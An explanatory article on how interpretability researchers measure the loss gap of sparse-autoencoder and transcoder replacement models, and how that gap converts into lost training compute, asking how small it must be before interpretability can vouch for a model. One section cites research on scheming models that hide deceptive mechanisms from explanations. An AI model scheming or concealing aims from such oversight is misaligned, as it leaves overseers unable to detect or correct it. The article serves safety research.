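# How small a residual loss gap must be before interpretability can vouch for a model

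## What a loss gap is and what it is meant to show

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the computations inside it. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, need explaining because nobody designed their inner workings. An automatic training process sets billions of numbers, and the developers find out afterwards what the model can do. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) contrasts this with a car, which engineers can assess and repair from the specifications of its components. One standard way to check an explanation of part of a model is to replace that part with the explained version and measure how much worse the model then predicts text. The increase in prediction error is the loss gap.

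### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it, and runs the model again. To score a model, a researcher uses existing text, so the right answer at each position is the token that follows.

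The usual score is cross-entropy loss. For a single token it equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after the first five words. The loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats. If someone alters the model and the probability drops to 0.4, the loss rises to −ln 0.4, or 0.916 nats, an increase of 0.223. The increase depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a fall from 0.05 to 0.04 also raises the loss by 0.223 nats.

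A model's overall loss is the average of these values over many thousands of tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports a loss of 2.725 nats per token on Wikipedia text for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. This corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 6.6 per cent for the right token. Most sentences can continue in many reasonable ways, so even a good model often gives the right token a low probability, and no amount of training would bring the loss to zero.

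### Layers, activations and the devices that rewrite them

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. A typical layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Activations are the numbers the model computes at these steps for a particular text. They change with the input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

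Activations are hard to interpret directly because a single activation value often responds to many unrelated things. The leading explanation, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to overlap (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). If this is right, explaining the activations requires some way to separate the concepts.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most familiar attempt. An SAE turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of feature values, *f* = σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>), in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the activation from that list as *x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>. Here σ sets weak values to zero, and each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is one feature's direction. Training pushes *x̂* towards *x* while keeping few features active. Delisle and Tan used four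 times as many features as the activation has numbers and allowed 64 of them to be active at once. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one of the larger SAEs, with 16 million features, on GPT-4. Once an SAE is trained, researchers look at the passages on which a feature is active and try to name what they have in common. One feature in GPT-4 was active on phrases about things, especially people, being flawed.

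An SAE describes an activation at one point in the model and can stand in for it, but does not show how the model computed it. A transcoder is meant to show this by standing in for a step of the computation. It receives the same input as an MLP and learns to produce the same output using sparse features. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* describes a transcoder as a wider MLP layer of which only a small part is active at a time.

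### The substitution test

The test itself needs two runs over the same text, which should be text that played no part in training the SAE or transcoder. On the first run, the researcher leaves the model alone and records its loss. On the second, a program intercepts the activation *x* at a chosen layer, at every position in the text, and passes it through the SAE. It then writes the reconstruction *x̂* back in place of *x*, and the later layers compute their updates from *x̂*. When the activation in question is the whole residual stream, these layers have no other source of information about the text, so anything that the SAE dropped is gone for the rest of the computation. The altered model is the replacement model, and the definition follows:

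loss gap = loss of the replacement model − loss of the original model, on the same text.

When Delisle and Tan did this at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose from 2.725 to 2.814 nats, a gap of 0.089 nats, or 3.3 per cent of the original loss. The typical probability of the right token fell from 6.6 to 6.0 per cent. Delisle and Tan call the gap "splice cost", while Gao and colleagues call it "delta cross-entropy". Papers often report it only as a percentage, as in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares the gap with the increase in loss from replacing the activation with zeros.

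Comparing *x̂* with *x* directly can mislead, though it is simpler because it skips the second run. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, reproduced 99.96 per cent of the variance in its activations, against 99.6 per cent for their SAEs on the much older GPT-2. Yet the loss gap was 0.115 nats for Qwen and only 0.081 for GPT-2. Almost all the variance in Qwen's activations lies along a single direction, which the SAE reproduces nearly perfectly, but it misses a third of the combined variance in the other directions. The loss gap weights each error by its effect on the prediction, which makes it more relevant to explaining behaviour.

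The gap is an average, so very different kinds of damage can produce the same figure. A gap of 0.089 nats could mean that every correct token lost 8.5 per cent of its probability, or that one token in fifty lost almost 99 per cent while the rest were untouched. A small gap also does not show that anybody understands the features. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited features, only one of them active at a time. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly, leaving no gap, but it would be a lookup table with no structure worth studying.

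How much of the model the researcher replaces matters as well. An SAE at one layer tests only a description of what passes through that layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with transcoder features, leaving only attention as it was. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later ones. This is a harder test because each transcoder after the first receives inputs that earlier transcoders have distorted, although it learned from undistorted ones, and the errors can compound. Their largest version matched the original model's top prediction on half of the test prompts. The researchers had excluded easy cases by sampling only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent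 confidence.

### Three claims that a small gap might support

Researchers use loss gaps to support conclusions of very different strengths. The most modest is that a method is making progress. Delisle and Tan found that if they set aside Qwen's dominant direction before training the SAE and restored it afterwards, the gap shrank from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar measure to compare SAEs at different places in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and found that SAEs on the residual stream and on MLP outputs tended to preserve performance better than SAEs on attention outputs. Comparisons like these require only that the model and the text stay the same and that the SAEs be about equally sparse. They don't require a threshold, because reducing the gap is progress even if the remaining gap is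 large.

A stronger claim is that researchers understand a particular behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the name of an invented organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an open bracket and the letter N, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". They traced the answer to features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each of which promoted other features for the word's first letter in the right position. To study a single prompt, they added the transcoders' errors back in so that the output matched the original exactly. This made the gap on that prompt zero by construction, so it could not count as evidence for the explanation. The evidence had to come from interventions, in which they altered individual features and checked whether the rest of the model responded as their diagram predicted. It generally did, with some deviations.

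The intervention step is needed because an explanation can be wrong even when the outputs match. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a toy network whose true workings were known. Cross-layer transcoders matched its outputs but wrongly represented a computation of several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts. A claim about one behaviour is narrow, however, so if the acronym explanation passes its tests, a large loss gap on legal documents or computer code doesn't undermine it.

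For interpretability to vouch for a model, it must support the most ambitious claim, that nothing dangerous remains unexplained anywhere in the model. This goal has helped motivate the field for years. *Toy Models of Superposition* presents listing every feature in a network as the most promising way to rule out certain harmful behaviours, including ones nobody thought to test for. OpenAI also hopes that interpretability will one day give "strong assurances" about the behaviour of powerful models.

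Vouching demands the most because it is a claim about what researchers have not found. Finding one deceptive mechanism may be enough to show that a model deceives its users, even if the rest of the network is not understood, but showing that no such mechanism exists requires accounting for every place it could be. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue among AI safety researchers, argued that if an explanation leaves out most of a model's components, the omitted ones could contain scheming, meaning that the model hides its own aims behind cooperative behaviour. The participant thought strong evidence of deception would be much easier to supply than strong evidence against it. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, describes this as the problem of proving a negative, and asks whether it would require understanding 90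 per cent of the model, or 99, or 99.99.

Anyone who wants to vouch for a model needs the loss gap to be small in absolute terms, because the gap measures what the explanation left out. Plenty of useful work can be done despite a large gap. For example, Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains that his team at Google DeepMind has stopped pursuing complete understanding in favour of methods it can test on concrete safety problems in current models.

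A gap can be a tiny share of the total loss and still include most of what distinguishes a strong model from a weak one. Much of a model's improvement over a badly damaged version comes from basic syntax and other things that weak models also learn, so an explanation can capture all of that and miss the rest. Delisle and Tan measured this in two Pythia models. The intact 6.9-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.967 nats and the intact 1.4-billion-parameter model 3.190, a difference of 0.223 nats, which is equivalent to assigning the correct token a probability of 0.5 rather than 0.4. Substituting an SAE at one layer of the larger model raised its loss by 0.238 nats, or 8 per cent, which left it slightly worse than the smaller model. These were small SAEs, trained on only five million tokens, and an improved version from the same study put the larger model just ahead again. But a similar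 pattern appears with far greater resources. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss that zeroing the activation would have caused, yet the resulting model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

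## How a loss gap becomes a percentage

The 98.2 per cent that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4 is a loss-recovered figure, which is the usual way to turn a loss gap into a percentage. It takes one more run of the model than the substitution test does. On the extra run, the researcher replaces the activation with something useless and records how badly the model then predicts the text. This ablated loss marks the zero point of the scale, and the original model's loss marks 100 per cent:

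loss recovered = (ablated loss − replacement loss) / (ablated loss − original loss).

Rearranging gives 1 − loss gap / (ablated loss − original loss), so a given gap lowers the percentage less when the ablation does more damage. A researcher can therefore raise the percentage by choosing a more destructive ablation, without improving the explanation.

### What counts as knowing nothing

Zero ablation, a very common choice, sets the activation to a vector of zeros. This can make a model's predictions much worse than uniform guessing. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues zeroed the residual stream at layer 13 of Gemma-7B, one of Google's open models, and the loss rose from 2.54 to 30.36 nats. Giving each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens the same probability would produce a loss of ln 256,000, or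 12.45 nats. The later layers never received an all-zero activation in training, and they turn it into confident wrong predictions. If zero ablation counts as 0 per cent of the loss recovered and the original model as 100 per cent, uniform guessing recovers 64 per cent.

Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many texts, so the later layers receive a more normal input that carries no information about the current text. Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider this baseline better justified, although they used zero ablation. Under mean ablation, an SAE's score approaches zero as its number of active features does, but under zero ablation the score stays positive. This is because an SAE with no active features still outputs its constant term, which training pushes towards the average activation.

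Switching from zero ablation to mean ablation may lower the score by only a few points. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, by Bussmann and Leask, scored ten SAEs both ways. One for GPT-2 with only 768 features, as many as the activation has dimensions, went from 91.5 per cent under zero ablation to 87.6 under mean ablation. Another with 98,304 features went from 98.0 to 97.0. The unexplained share grew by about half in both cases, but the scores stayed high because a mean-ablated model still performs very badly.

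Resample ablation replaces an activation with one from a different text, chosen at random. The later layers receive a normal activation that describes the wrong text, so the ablation gives them wrong information instead of only removing information.

A researcher can also set the zero point with a simple predictor, without altering the model. A unigram model assigns every token its overall frequency, whatever the text. This baseline comes closest to knowing nothing about the text, since token frequencies are the best guess available to someone who has read none of it. A bigram model predicts each token from how often it follows the previous one. With this baseline, the explanation gets credit only for what it captures beyond the statistics of adjacent tokens.

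Suppose that the original model has a loss of 2 nats and the replacement model a loss of 3. The typical probability of the right token falls from 13.5 to 5.0 per cent, whatever the baseline. With illustrative losses for the baselines, the percentages come out like this:

| Baseline | Baseline loss (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 13 | 91% |
| Uniform guessing among 50,000 tokens | 10.8 | 89% |
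| Unigram model | 7 | 80% |
| Bigram model | 5 | 67% |
| Small trained language model | 3.2 | 17% |

The choice of baseline also changes the score in a published case. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda used an SAE that raised the loss of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, from 2.88 to 3.06 nats. They reported loss recovered of around 97.5 per cent, using a zero-ablated loss above 10 nats as the baseline. The same SAE would score 92 per cent against a baseline of 5 nats, and 44 per cent against a small model with a loss of 3.2 nats. Conmy and Nanda did not think the SAE was particularly good, because most of its features were dead, meaning they practically never activated.

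The denominator also depends on where in the model the SAE is inserted. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, zeroing the MLP output raises the loss by only 0.045 nats, because later layers still receive the rest of the residual stream. Zeroing the residual stream itself raises the loss by almost 28 nats. One of the ordinary SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on the residual stream at this layer recovered 96.8 per cent of the loss, while one trained on the MLP output recovered 51.0 per cent. Yet the residual-stream SAE left a gap of 0.90 nats, about forty times the MLP SAE's 0.022. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that the raw change in loss may be more informative for this reason, and they switched to it in their next paper.

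### Why high percentages come cheaply

Even a weak model closes most of the loss gap between a broken model and a good one. *Dmitry's Koan*, a post about how precisely an explanation has to fit, gives an extreme example. It claims that statistics on sequences of up to three or four tokens account for almost all of a large Llama model's improvement in loss over a transformer with random weights. A table of these statistics would still predict text worse than GPT-1, OpenAI's model from 2018, or even a much smaller transformer, so nobody would conclude that Llama is such a table.

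The post offers no measurements, but Delisle and Tan's figures for the Pythia models allow a similar comparison. These models share a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so their losses are directly comparable. The two smallest, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, had losses of 4.540 and 3.953 nats, and the largest, with 6.9 billion, had a loss of 2.967. If uniform guessing counts as zero and the largest model as 100 per cent, the 70-million-parameter model recovers 80 per cent of the loss with about a hundredth of the parameters. The 160-million-parameter model recovers 87 per cent and the 1.4-billion-parameter model 97. The largest model with Delisle and Tan's standard SAE in place also recovers 97 per cent. All the weaker models therefore fall within the last 20 points of this scale, and any difference between the two largest has to fit within the last three.

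An SAE can also score well without having learned much. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values. These SAEs explained 79 per cent of the variance in the activations, against 85 per cent for normal SAEs. Their features scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, against 0.90. The 79 per cent measures reconstruction rather than loss recovered, but it shows why a percentage needs to be compared with the score of a nearly random SAE.

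Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four SAE designs they tried explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all from among the most frequent. An average score depends mainly on the common features, so an SAE can score well while missing nearly all the rare ones.

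### Why researchers kept zero ablation

People who report these percentages know about the problem. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues announced *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) on the AI Alignment Forum. In the comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI, the lead author of the GPT-4 study, asked why zero ablation should be the most relevant baseline. In his experiments, zero ablation completely destroyed the loss. He guessed that GPT-2 would probably recover 90 per cent of GPT-4's loss on this measure, even though it explains only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's capabilities. He suggested measuring the lost training compute instead.

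Neel Nanda, a co-author, replied that the baseline was "pretty sketchy". He preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream, but agreed that Gao's objection applied there too. He argued that the choice didn't matter for this paper because it only compared gated SAEs with ordinary ones. When the model and the site stay the same, a different baseline rescales all the scores without changing their order.

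Arthur Conmy, another co-author, also didn't think zero ablation was a great baseline. He said the team had used it mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, and that it was a bit easier to explain than mean ablation, which requires specifying which texts the average covers. He added that the updated paper would list the raw losses so that anyone could rescale them. Conmy expected Gao's compute measure to be a useful but expensive supplement, because it requires data on smaller language models. Gao answered that smaller models cost little compared with the large one and that many model families already include them.

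Nanda's defence is sound for ranking methods, which is what the paper did, but it doesn't carry over to vouching for a model.

### Errors that cancel in the average

Reporting the gap in nats removes the baseline, but the gap is still an average, so tokens on which the replacement model does better than the original can cancel out tokens on which it does worse. Sometimes the replacement does better on average. At an attention site in layer 27 of Gemma-7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found SAEs that recovered more than 100 per cent of the loss, so the gap was negative. They had trained the SAEs on text that differed from Gemma's own training data, and at this site even replacing the activation with its mean lowered the loss.

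The average loss gap can be zero even when the replacement model's predictions differ from the original's. Suppose only two tokens are possible at each of two positions in a text, and the original model gives each token a probability of 0.5. The replacement model gives the token that actually follows a probability of 0.8 at the first position and 0.3125 at the second. Its loss is 0.47 nats lower than the original's at the first position and 0.47 nats higher at the second, so the average gap is zero.

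One remedy is the mean absolute gap, which averages the differences after dropping their signs. In the example it equals 0.47 nats. At least one proposed certificate for replacement models relies on an absolute gap. However, errors can still cancel within a document if a researcher computes the gap for each document and only then drops the sign.

The other remedy, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the two models' full distributions at every position. If *P*(*v*) is the probability that the original model gives to token *v* and *Q*(*v*) the probability from the replacement model, then

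KL = Σ *P*(*v*) ln [*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*)],

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. KL is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so an error at one position cannot offset an error at another. In the example it averages 0.15 nats.

The loss gap at a position is ln [*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*)] for the token that actually came next. KL divergence is the average of this quantity when the token is sampled from the original model, so it is the gap one would expect on text the original model had written. People wrote most of the text in these tests, and the original model doesn't predict it perfectly, so a replacement could predict it better. KL counts such an improvement as an error, which is right for judging an explanation, because an explanation should reproduce the model's mistakes too.

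KL also detects changes that the absolute gap does not. A replacement model could keep the probability of the token that came next but scramble the probabilities of all the alternatives, which would leave the absolute gap at zero while making KL positive. But KL gives little weight to things the original model rarely does. If the original model gives a token a probability of one in 10,000 and the replacement gives it one in 10 billion, the replacement has almost erased the behaviour, yet this token adds only about 0.0014 nats to the KL at that position. Averaging over thousands of other positions then dilutes it further.

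### Measures in papers from 2026

Researchers still use zero ablation. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports recovered cross-entropy relative to zeroed activations for SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, following the set-up of SAEBench, a benchmark suite for SAEs. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* uses the same baseline, and one of its main results is that a heavily compressed SAE for Qwen2.5-3B kept 84 per cent of the loss recovered by the full-size version. This is a percentage of a percentage. If the full-size SAE had recovered 95 per cent, the compressed one would have recovered about 80 per cent, leaving four times as much unexplained. Both papers compare SAE designs on the same activations, so Nanda's defence applies to both.

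Other researchers report the gap in raw nats, as Delisle and Tan do for nine models, or use KL divergence. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) includes KL in the training objective, so that the transcoders learn to preserve the model's outputs as well as its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a method that decomposes a model's weights rather than its activations. This method also trains on KL, and the researchers retrained the competing transcoders with the same objective to make the comparison fair.

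They then tested the transcoders in three ways. In the first test, they replaced one MLP at a time. In the second, they replaced all the MLPs but gave each transcoder the undistorted input from the original model. In the third, they replaced all the MLPs and let errors from earlier layers pass through to later ones. A perfectly faithful replacement would get similar results on all three, but a KL figure for an imperfect one means little unless the paper states which test produced it.

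The choice between KL and reconstruction error can change which replacement ranks higher. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests a replacement for the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B that keeps only a few of each MLP's neurons. Without further training, it did badly on both measures. With a trained linear map added to its output, it had lower KL than transcoders but still reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately.

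## Converting a loss gap into lost training compute

Gao suggests measuring lost training compute, which is a more demanding comparison than the ablation baseline. The researcher estimates how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the replacement model, instead of measuring how far the replacement model is from a broken one. If that compute is a tenth of what was used to train the original model, the compute-equivalent fraction is 10 per cent. The estimate requires a curve that relates loss to training compute.

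### Scaling laws and the floor under the loss

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into training it. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>

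*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from its limited training data. Both shrink towards zero as the model and its data grow, so the total loss approaches *E*, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the reducible loss, *R* = *L* − *E*.

Training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), is roughly *C* = 6*ND*, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works out the best split by substituting *D* = *C*/6*N* into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero. The best *N* then grows as *C*<sup>*β*/(*α*+*β*)</sup> and the best *D* as *C*<sup>*α*/(*α*+*β*)</sup>. If we put these back into the formula, both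 terms of the reducible loss shrink at the same rate, so they merge into one:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *kC*<sup>−*a*</sup>, where *a* = *αβ*/(*α* + *β*).

Since *α* and *β* are nearly equal, the best model size and the best number of tokens both grow roughly as the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, but scored 67.6 per cent to Gopher's 60.0 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore perform quite differently, so the "ordinary model" in the comparison has to be one that divides its compute sensibly between model size and tokens.

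### From nats to a share of the compute

The original model has reducible loss *R* = *kC*<sup>−*a*</sup>. The replacement model has reducible loss *R* + gap. Let *f* be the compute-equivalent fraction, so that an ordinary model trained with compute *fC* would have the same loss as the replacement. Then

*R* + gap = *k*(*fC*)<sup>−*a*</sup> = *R f*<sup>−*a*</sup>.

Dividing by *R* and solving for *f* gives

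*f* = (1 + gap/*R*)<sup>−1/*a*</sup>,

and solving for the gap gives the largest one that still keeps a fraction *f* of the compute:

gap = *R*(*f*<sup>−*a*</sup> − 1).

Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants predict a loss of about 1.94 nats for Chinchilla. The floor is 1.69, so *R* is about 0.247, and *a* is about 0.154. The table shows the loss gap equivalent to cutting Chinchilla's training compute to each share of the original. The second column gives the size of an ordinary model trained with that much compute. The last column gives the loss recovered, assuming zero ablation raises the loss to 13 nats.

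| Compute kept | Ordinary model with that compute | Loss gap (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66 billion parameters, 1.33 trillion tokens | 0.004 | 99.96% |
| 50% | 49 billion parameters, 0.99 trillion tokens | 0.028 | 99.75% |
| 10% | 22 billion parameters, 0.44 trillion tokens | 0.105 | 99.05% |
| 1% | 7 billion parameters, 0.14 trillion tokens | 0.254 | 97.7% |

A replacement model that recovers 99 per cent of the loss therefore has the same loss as a model trained with less than a tenth of the compute. Models trained with anywhere from a hundredth of Chinchilla's compute to nearly all of it would score between 97.7 and 100 per cent on this scale.

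The conversion is so steep because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Ten times as much compute reduces the reducible loss by only 30 per cent, and halving it takes about 90 times as much. A small increase in loss is therefore equivalent to losing a large share of the training compute. For very small gaps, *f* is approximately 1 − gap/(*aR*), so each thousandth of a nat is equivalent to losing about 2.6 per cent of Chinchilla's compute. Keeping 99 per cent would allow a gap of only 0.0004 nats.

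A fraction of 10 per cent means that the replacement predicts text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the original model's compute. It doesn't measure the share of the original model's mechanisms that researchers have explained.

### How much depends on the floor

Researchers can't observe *E* directly, so they infer it from how the loss curve flattens as models grow. A small error in *E* causes a proportionally much larger error in *R*, because *R* is a small difference between two larger numbers. If the loss is 1.94, raising the estimate of *E* from 1.69 to 1.82, a change of less than 8 per cent, cuts *R* by about half.

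The published Chinchilla constants contain an error of about this size. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the original data points from the colours of a plot and refitted the formula without five outliers, which gave a floor of 1.817. They traced the discrepancy partly to the original team's optimiser, which had stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of that team's lead authors later confirmed. The original paper had also rounded *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

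The next table applies each set of constants to a model of Chinchilla's size and data.

| Constants | Floor *E* | Reducible loss *R* | Exponent *a* | Gap that keeps 50% | Compute kept after a gap of 0.105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 1.69 | 0.247 | 0.154 | 0.028 | 10% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.227 | 0.155 | 0.026 | 9% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.157 | 0.178 | 0.021 | 6% |
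| Besiroglu and colleagues, with outliers | 1.89 | 0.125 | 0.196 | 0.018 | 4% |

The refit is more credible than the original fit. It fits the recovered data better, and it implies a best ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods and the ratio they used to train Chinchilla. Their original constants imply about 70. If the refit is right, the gaps in the first table are too large, and keeping 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the compute would allow gaps of about 0.003, 0.021 and 0.080 nats.

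The refit is also uncertain, as Besiroglu and colleagues give the floor a standard error of 0.03. If we move the floor up or down by that much and hold the predicted loss and the exponent fixed, the compute left after a gap of 0.105 nats ranges from 3 to 8 per cent. This check is rough because the other constants would shift to compensate in a real fit. Even so, a compute-equivalent fraction based on borrowed constants is accurate to within a factor of two or three at best.

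The floor also depends on the kind of text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and the result implies a floor of about 1.87 nats. Subtracting one dataset's floor from a loss measured on another gives a meaningless *R*. Changing the tokenizer causes the same problem, because the loss is an average per token.

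The ratio of the gap to the reducible loss, *R*, is much less sensitive to the choice of constants, but *R* is hard to determine. To keep half the compute, the gap must stay below 11 per cent of *R* with the original constants and below 13 per cent with the refit. To keep 90 per cent, it must stay below 1.6 and 1.9 per cent respectively.

### A fixed percentage becomes more lenient as models improve

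For a given exponent, the gap that keeps a fraction *f* of the compute is a fixed multiple of *R*, so the permitted gap shrinks as models improve and *R* falls. The loss-recovered scale does not adjust this way, because its denominator hardly changes when the original loss falls by a tenth of a nat.

Suppose that a safety standard required 99.75 per cent of the loss to be recovered, with zero ablation always giving a loss of 13 nats. On the original Chinchilla constants, this is what it would demand of successively larger models:

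| Training compute | Reducible loss (nats) | Gap that keeps 50% | Compute kept at 99.75% recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.247 | 0.028 | 50% |
| 100 times Chinchilla | 0.122 | 0.014 | 26% |
| 10,000 times Chinchilla | 0.060 | 0.007 | 8% |

The standard looks the same for every model, but for the largest it permits a replacement that has lost more than nine tenths of the training compute. A fixed limit in nats has the same defect, and so does a fixed limit on KL divergence if KL grows in step with the loss gap.

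Explanations also become harder to produce as models grow. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active features held constant, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed SAEs with more features to reach the same reconstruction error. A developer who wants to keep *f* constant from one generation of models to the next therefore has to reach a smaller loss gap, even though an SAE of the same size would reconstruct the larger model's activations less accurately.

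### The GPT-4 result and other estimates

Gao and colleagues' figure of 10 per cent for GPT-4 is the best-known compute-equivalent fraction. They had access to a series of smaller models with the same architecture and training set-up, which the conversion ideally requires. They inserted their SAE five sixths of the way through the network and ran the model on contexts of 64 tokens.

OpenAI described the result as the performance of a model trained with "roughly 10x less compute", which is a reduction of about 90 per cent. On the first table's curve, losing 90 per cent of training compute produces a gap of 0.105 nats, 26 times the 0.004 nats produced by losing 10 per cent. OpenAI thought that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features, compared with the 16 million in this SAE.

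The GPT-4 result also shows the risk of using another model's curve. If the ablated loss was 13 nats and GPT-4 followed the Chinchilla curve, the SAE's loss-recovered score of 98.2 per cent would mean a gap of about 0.2 nats, which leaves 2 per cent of the compute rather than 10 per cent. For that score to match 10 per cent of the compute on the Chinchilla curve, the ablated loss would have to be about 7.8 nats. GPT-4 has its own curve, and a context of 64 tokens presumably raises the loss of every model in the family, so there is no reason to expect the Chinchilla constants to apply.

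After the GPT-4 result, one interpretability researcher extrapolated from Chinchilla curves and guessed that most SAEs leave a model with the equivalent of 1 to 10 per cent of its training compute, or less. The guess is for one SAE at one layer, so replacing several layers could increase the loss further. The researcher said most published scores were hard to convert into compute, but would have been surprised if any SAE had reached 50 per cent on a model of reasonable quality.

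The Pythia losses that Delisle and Tan published in 2026 give a more recent figure without any curve fitting. All the Pythia models trained on the same number of tokens, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their number of parameters. The 1.4-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the 6.9-billion-parameter model with the standard SAE in place, and it used about a fifth as much compute. The fraction is therefore a little under 20 per cent. This is probably too high, because the smaller model saw over 200 tokens per parameter, far more than the compute-optimal ratio. A somewhat larger model trained on less text could have matched its loss with less compute.

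The Pythia fraction is higher than GPT-4's, but this doesn't mean the Pythia SAEs are better, because the models, layers and texts all differ. A stronger model also loses a larger share of its compute to the same gap, as the last table shows.

### How accurate the curve has to be

Two real objections to the compute measure are that scaling curves take a lot of compute to produce and that they are unreliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for sets of constants that fit the same training runs almost equally well. In a synthetic example, two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible error gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a certain loss that differed by a factor of 74.6. For four real collections of training runs, they looked for alternatives that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's answer, and the compute estimates differed by factors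 of between 14 and 146.

But those disagreements arose when the researchers extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the largest model in the data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) similarly found that the Chinchilla formula describes the runs it was fitted to well, but its predictions get worse the further one goes beyond them. Converting a loss gap instead means finding a model smaller than the original whose loss would match the replacement's. The original already exists, so its loss is known, and anyone who also has several smaller models from the same family can interpolate between them.

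The floor matters much less when siblings are available. A sibling trained with half the compute has a higher loss than the original, and the difference between the two losses is the gap that corresponds to keeping 50 per cent of the compute. A researcher can measure this gap directly without knowing *E*, *k* or *a*, and needs formulas only to interpolate between siblings, or to borrow a curve from another model when there are no siblings.

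A stricter test takes more compute. To find out whether a replacement keeps 10 per cent of the compute, a developer needs one extra training run with a tenth of the original compute. Testing directly for 90 per cent would require a run nearly as large as the original, to detect a difference of 0.003 or 0.004 nats. Interpolating between the original and a model trained the same way with half the compute takes less, but the errors in both losses then have to be small compared with that difference.

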